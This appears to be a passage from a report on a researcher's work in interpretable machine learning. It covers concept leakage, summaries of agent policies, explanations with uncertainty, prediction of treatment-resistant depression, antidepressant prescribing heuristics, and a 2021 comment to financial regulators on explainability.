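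Parisini and colleagues advise researchers to check first whether the true concepts are enough to predict the answer. A concept-based model is the wrong choice for the data if they are not and no more labels are available. If the concepts are enough, making them yes-or-no prevents leakage as these measures define it. In their tests, this usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell more when the final step was too simple for the task, dropping from 99.8% to 85.4% on one set of images.

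However, a model can have a low leakage score without being interpretable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both scores for four types of concept-based model. One type scored almost zero for leakage because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain the prediction.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) rejects the aim of eliminating leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. The paper proposes letting the extra information in but adding a penalty during training for mistakes the model makes when all its concepts have their true values, which encourages the model to keep using the concepts.

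Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on photographs of birds with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 added unlabeled values identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate. On average, about 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same as in the model without leakage. Without the penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

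This shows that the two models weigh the concepts similarly, but it doesn't answer the objection from 2021. The extra 26 percentage points come from information that the concepts don't show, and 500 small weights can add up to a large influence. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. That seems doubtful for a model with yes-or-no concepts and a simple final step, since its predictions, however poor, depend on nothing else. The argument is stronger on practical grounds, because many users would accept a partial explanation in exchange for so much more accuracy, particularly if they could still correct the model.

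Corrections are less dependable than this suggests. The penalty applies when every concept is correct, but a busy user will check only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found that correcting some concepts can make predictions worse, because the rest of the model may have adapted to the original errors. Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored this paper.

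Verghese and colleagues trained models with 50 concepts on bird images and corrected the concepts one by one, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty alone, 91.2% of these sequences included a point at which predictions were worse on average than with no corrections. Adding a second penalty, which applies whenever one more correction makes a prediction worse, reduced this share to 51.4% and the average size of the worst setback by 93%. Accuracy without any corrections fell only from 78.2% to 78.1%.

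About half of the sequences still did some harm, though usually very little. The corrections came from the dataset's labels in random order, whereas a person would choose which concepts to correct and would sometimes make mistakes.

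## Studies of AI agents, antidepressant prescribing and financial regulation

The models discussed so far make one prediction at a time. An agent makes a series of decisions, each of which can change the situation it faces next. Examples include software that drives a car or adjusts a patient's drugs over several months. An agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action to every situation, or state. Even a simple policy can cover more states than anyone could read through, so researchers sometimes show people a policy summary, a small set of states with the action the agent takes in each, and people have to infer what it does in the others.

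### Choosing examples of an agent's behavior

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) is about how to choose those examples. It argues that the best examples depend on how the reader generalizes from them. Lage was joint first author with Daphna Lifschitz of the Technion in Israel. Their co-authors were Ofra Amir, also of the Technion, and Doshi-Velez.

A summary of an agent moving around a grid of colored tiles might show it walking past a green tile to reach a blue one. One reader might conclude that the agent prefers blue to green, then predict its other moves by planning routes to blue tiles. Inverse reinforcement learning does this computationally, by inferring rewards that would explain the agent's behavior and working out the best actions for those rewards. Another reader might look for the example most like the new state and expect the same action.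 Imitation learning works in roughly this way, without inferring a goal.

Lage and colleagues turned this into an optimization problem. From all the agent's state-action pairs, choose the set T of k examples that maximizes

ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*)

Here π\* is the agent's real policy, M is a model of how the reader generalizes, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that reader would reconstruct from the examples. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

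For a reader who infers goals, the method picks short sequences of moves that rule out as many alternative rewards as possible. Once one sequence shows that the agent prefers blue to green, another showing only that preference adds nothing. For a reader who relies on similarity, the method picks separate states, each time adding the one that leaves the fewest errors on the states not shown. A second move toward blue could help this reader if it starts from a tile with different surroundings.

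They first tested the two kinds of summary on computer readers, in three settings:

- a 9-by-9 grid with five kinds of tile, worth between −100 and 100 points
- a small Pac-Man game with one food pellet and one ghost
- a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent sees six biomarkers and decides which of two drugs to give, if any

Inferring goals reconstructed the policy more accurately in the grid, while generalizing by similarity was more accurate in the other two settings. Each computer reader usually did much better with the summary designed for it. The main exception was Pac-Man, where the goal-inferring reader did about as well with either summary.

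### How people read the summaries

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk for the grid and HIV settings. They disguised the names of the disease, drugs and biomarkers so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. Each participant saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table shows the share of correct predictions, alongside the computer readers' scores on the same questions.

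| | HIV treatment | Colored grid |
|---|---|---|
| People, similarity-based summary | 45% | 38% |
| People, goal-based summary | 33% | 37% |
| Computer readers, matching summary | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |

Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions. In the HIV setting, 78% described comparing the new states with the examples, and only one described anything like inferring a goal. The similarity-based summary suited how most participants reasoned, and it led to significantly better predictions. This supports only half of the matching idea, though, because too few participants inferred a goal to show whether a goal-based summary would have helped them.

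The grid had more of these readers. About 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described using similarity, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who described a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described similarity. But the participants who described a goal did no better with the goal-based summary than with the other one, whereas the matching summary had raised the goal-inferring computer reader's score on these questions from 22% to 100%. Only 20 participants described a goal, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but an effect as large as the computer's should have shown up.

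The gap between 66% and 27% also doesn't prove that inferring goals caused the better predictions. People explained their methods after the task, and those who had understood the agent may have been better able to describe its goals.

People did worse than the computer readers partly because they paid attention to different things. Some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by tile color. In the HIV setting, some compared the shapes of the bar graphs of the biomarkers. A summary designed for a reader who uses the right features may not help someone who uses different ones.

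Lage and colleagues suggest that people may rely on similarity when a domain is unfamiliar. The displays could also explain the difference, since the grid participants saw the whole map, including possible goals, while the HIV participants saw a set of separate graphs. The study used only one summary of each type per setting, so different examples might have changed the scores. Because people varied even within one setting, Lage and colleagues recommend human-in-the-loop methods that adapt the summary to the user.

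### Two studies with Lage as a mentor

Lage's CV describes a mentoring role in two other studies of how people use information about AI systems. The first, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), used a maze to test a different way of shortening the description of a policy, by referring to a policy the reader already knows. (Sanjana Narayanan is not the Menaka Narayanan of the decision-set experiments.) Participants memorized the simple strategy of a player called Alice, who goes up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if the way is blocked. They then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. A complete tree always gave the move, while a contrastive tree sometimes gave "same as Alice" instead.

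The small trees had four or five endpoints and the large ones nine or ten. People answered significantly faster with complete trees when both trees were large, and when the complete tree was smaller. When the contrastive tree was smaller, response times did not differ significantly, perhaps because needing to recall Alice's strategy canceled out the benefit of a smaller tree. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. The study excluded 36 of its 87 participants for failing practice questions, and the rest had only just learned Alice's strategy. A doctor comparing an agent's advice with their own usual practice would have much less to memorize, so contrastive explanations might work better there. According to the paper, they might also work better than complete trees that are too large to fit on a screen.

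In the second study, *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants gave an estimate, saw a model's prediction, and then revised their estimate. One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four also saw the model's uncertainty, drawn as a curve of likely rents that was narrow, wide, skewed or two-peaked.

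McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty makes people agree more with a model, whatever the shape of the uncertainty curve. The evidence for this is weak. The group that saw no curve gave final estimates furthest from the model's, but the differences among the five groups were not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they revised their estimates. People who had lived in the area started with estimates closer to the model's, revised them less, and ended up about as close to the model's as everyone else.

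The study also measured people's agreement with the model rather than their accuracy, since the apartments were hypothetical and the model's prediction was treated as the true rent. In the two-peaked condition, the prediction fell between the peaks, at a rent to which the model gave a low probability, and people still moved toward it. If a curve like this makes people more willing to accept a prediction that the curve shows is unlikely, it could make their decisions worse.

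### Predicting treatment-resistant depression

The two depression papers address clinical prediction and practice, not explanations. Lage wrote both with Doshi-Velez and the psychiatric researchers Thomas McCoy and Roy Perlis. Lage had already tested the concept-learning method on psychiatric records.

About a third of people with depression do not benefit enough from standard antidepressants. Doctors usually reserve more burdensome treatments, such as ketamine or magnetic brain stimulation, for patients who have already tried at least two drugs, a process that takes six months or more. In *Efficiently identifying individuals at high risk for treatment resistance*, Lage, McCoy and colleagues (2022) tried to predict at the first prescription which patients would be resistant to treatment.

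Lage and colleagues used records from two health systems in eastern Massachusetts, covering 2008 to 2017. They trained the model on patients from the first system, which had 22,006 in the study, and tested it on all 12,869 from the second. Its inputs were age, gender, race and the codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs from the 26 weeks before the first antidepressant. They counted a patient as resistant if doctors prescribed at least two more antidepressants within a year. By this definition, 4.9% of patients in the first system and 4.0% in the second were resistant.

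The best model, which combines many randomized decision trees, had an AUC of 0.652 in the second system, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A simpler logistic regression scored 0.614. Adding four weeks of data from after the first prescription made no meaningful difference. The AUC was similar for men and women, and for white and non-white patients.

Among 1,000 patients like those in the second system, about 40 would become resistant. A model set to catch 80% of them would flag 32, but it would also flag about 616 of the 960 others, so only one flagged patient in 20 would become resistant. Among the patients it did not flag, 97.7% would not become resistant, compared with 96% of all patients. Sending everyone flagged to a specialist would therefore be hard to justify. The model is more useful for ranking patients, since the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk became resistant at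 twice the average rate. Ranking could help researchers recruit for trials of new treatments, one of the uses Lage and colleagues propose.

The definition of resistance is also a limitation, because it includes people who change drugs twice because of side effects but excludes those who stay on a drug that isn't working. Lage and colleagues note that the records show prescriptions, not whether patients took the drugs, and omit treatment elsewhere. Iveson, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment resistant depression in electronic health records*, likewise point out that counting changes of antidepressant misses other clinical signs of resistance.

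### Do doctors follow rules of thumb?

Doctors commonly learn heuristics for choosing a first antidepressant, which might include giving a sedating drug to a patient who has trouble sleeping. Surveys suggest that practice varies widely, so in *Do clinicians follow heuristics in prescribing antidepressants?* (2022), Lage, Pradier and colleagues looked for signs of these heuristics in health records.

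Lage and colleagues examined the records of 45,955 patients with depression from psychiatric and other practices, again at two academic medical centers between 2008 and 2017. Prescriptions reflected the heuristics, but the effects were modest. Doctors may still have been applying what they had learned, because billing and prescription codes leave out much of what a patient tells a doctor, including which drugs they would rather avoid, and a doctor may have followed a rule because of a symptom that nobody coded. The comparison also can't show whether patients would do better if doctors followed the heuristics more closely.

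Answering that kind of question requires following patients after the drug is chosen. *Patients are more likely to continue antidepressants* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a *JAMA* study that did this for a web-based tool for choosing antidepressants. Patients whose drug was chosen with the tool were more likely to keep taking it and reported greater improvement in their symptoms.

### The 2021 comment to financial regulators

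In July 2021, Doshi-Velez's lab responded to a request for information from five US agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, about how financial institutions use AI. Doshi-Velez (2021) alone signed the cover letter, and the title page names Carlos Borges Torrealba Carpi. Lage did not sign the letter and is not named as a co-author, but the comment lists Lage among eight people who made "particularly engaged suggestions" in lab discussions. The attached file on Lage lists eight publications.

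The agencies had defined explainability as how an AI system uses inputs to produce outputs. The lab proposed a more practical definition, in which an explanation is whatever information about the AI lets a user make their decision. A regulator deciding whether a lending model is safe in general needs different information from an applicant disputing a loan refusal. Under this definition, being able to predict a model's output is enough for only some decisions.

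According to the comment, explanations matter most when no simple, reliable measure exists, such as when a bank is looking for errors or resolving a dispute. Statistics about thousands of loans can suggest discrimination but cannot show whether the bank treated one applicant unfairly. An aircraft collision-avoidance system, by contrast, relies on well-understood physics and needs rigorous testing instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions, the lab advised starting with models simple enough to inspect completely.

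Other recommendations concern what happens after a bank starts using a model:

- Outside auditors should check the model regularly, with penalties that increase if the bank leaves a problem unfixed.
- Banks should have a simpler model to fall back on.
- They should collect data on characteristics such as race, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a model is using other information as a stand-in.
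- Models should have the equivalent of a car's "check engine" light, so that small banks that buy their software can tell when something is wrong.

The last proposal is appealing, but the comment itself points out a limit. Engineers can specify in advance when a car's warning light should come on, whereas fairness depends on context and is much harder to reduce to a threshold. A warning light could therefore catch a drop in accuracy more easily than an unfair decision.

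The comment cites the 2018 human-in-the-loop paper and the 2019 decision-set experiments in its discussion of transparency, and the 2021 paper on concept leakage in its discussion of disputes. Lage's research thus informed the lab's position. However, the comment does not identify who proposed each recommendation, so none can be attributed to Lage individually.
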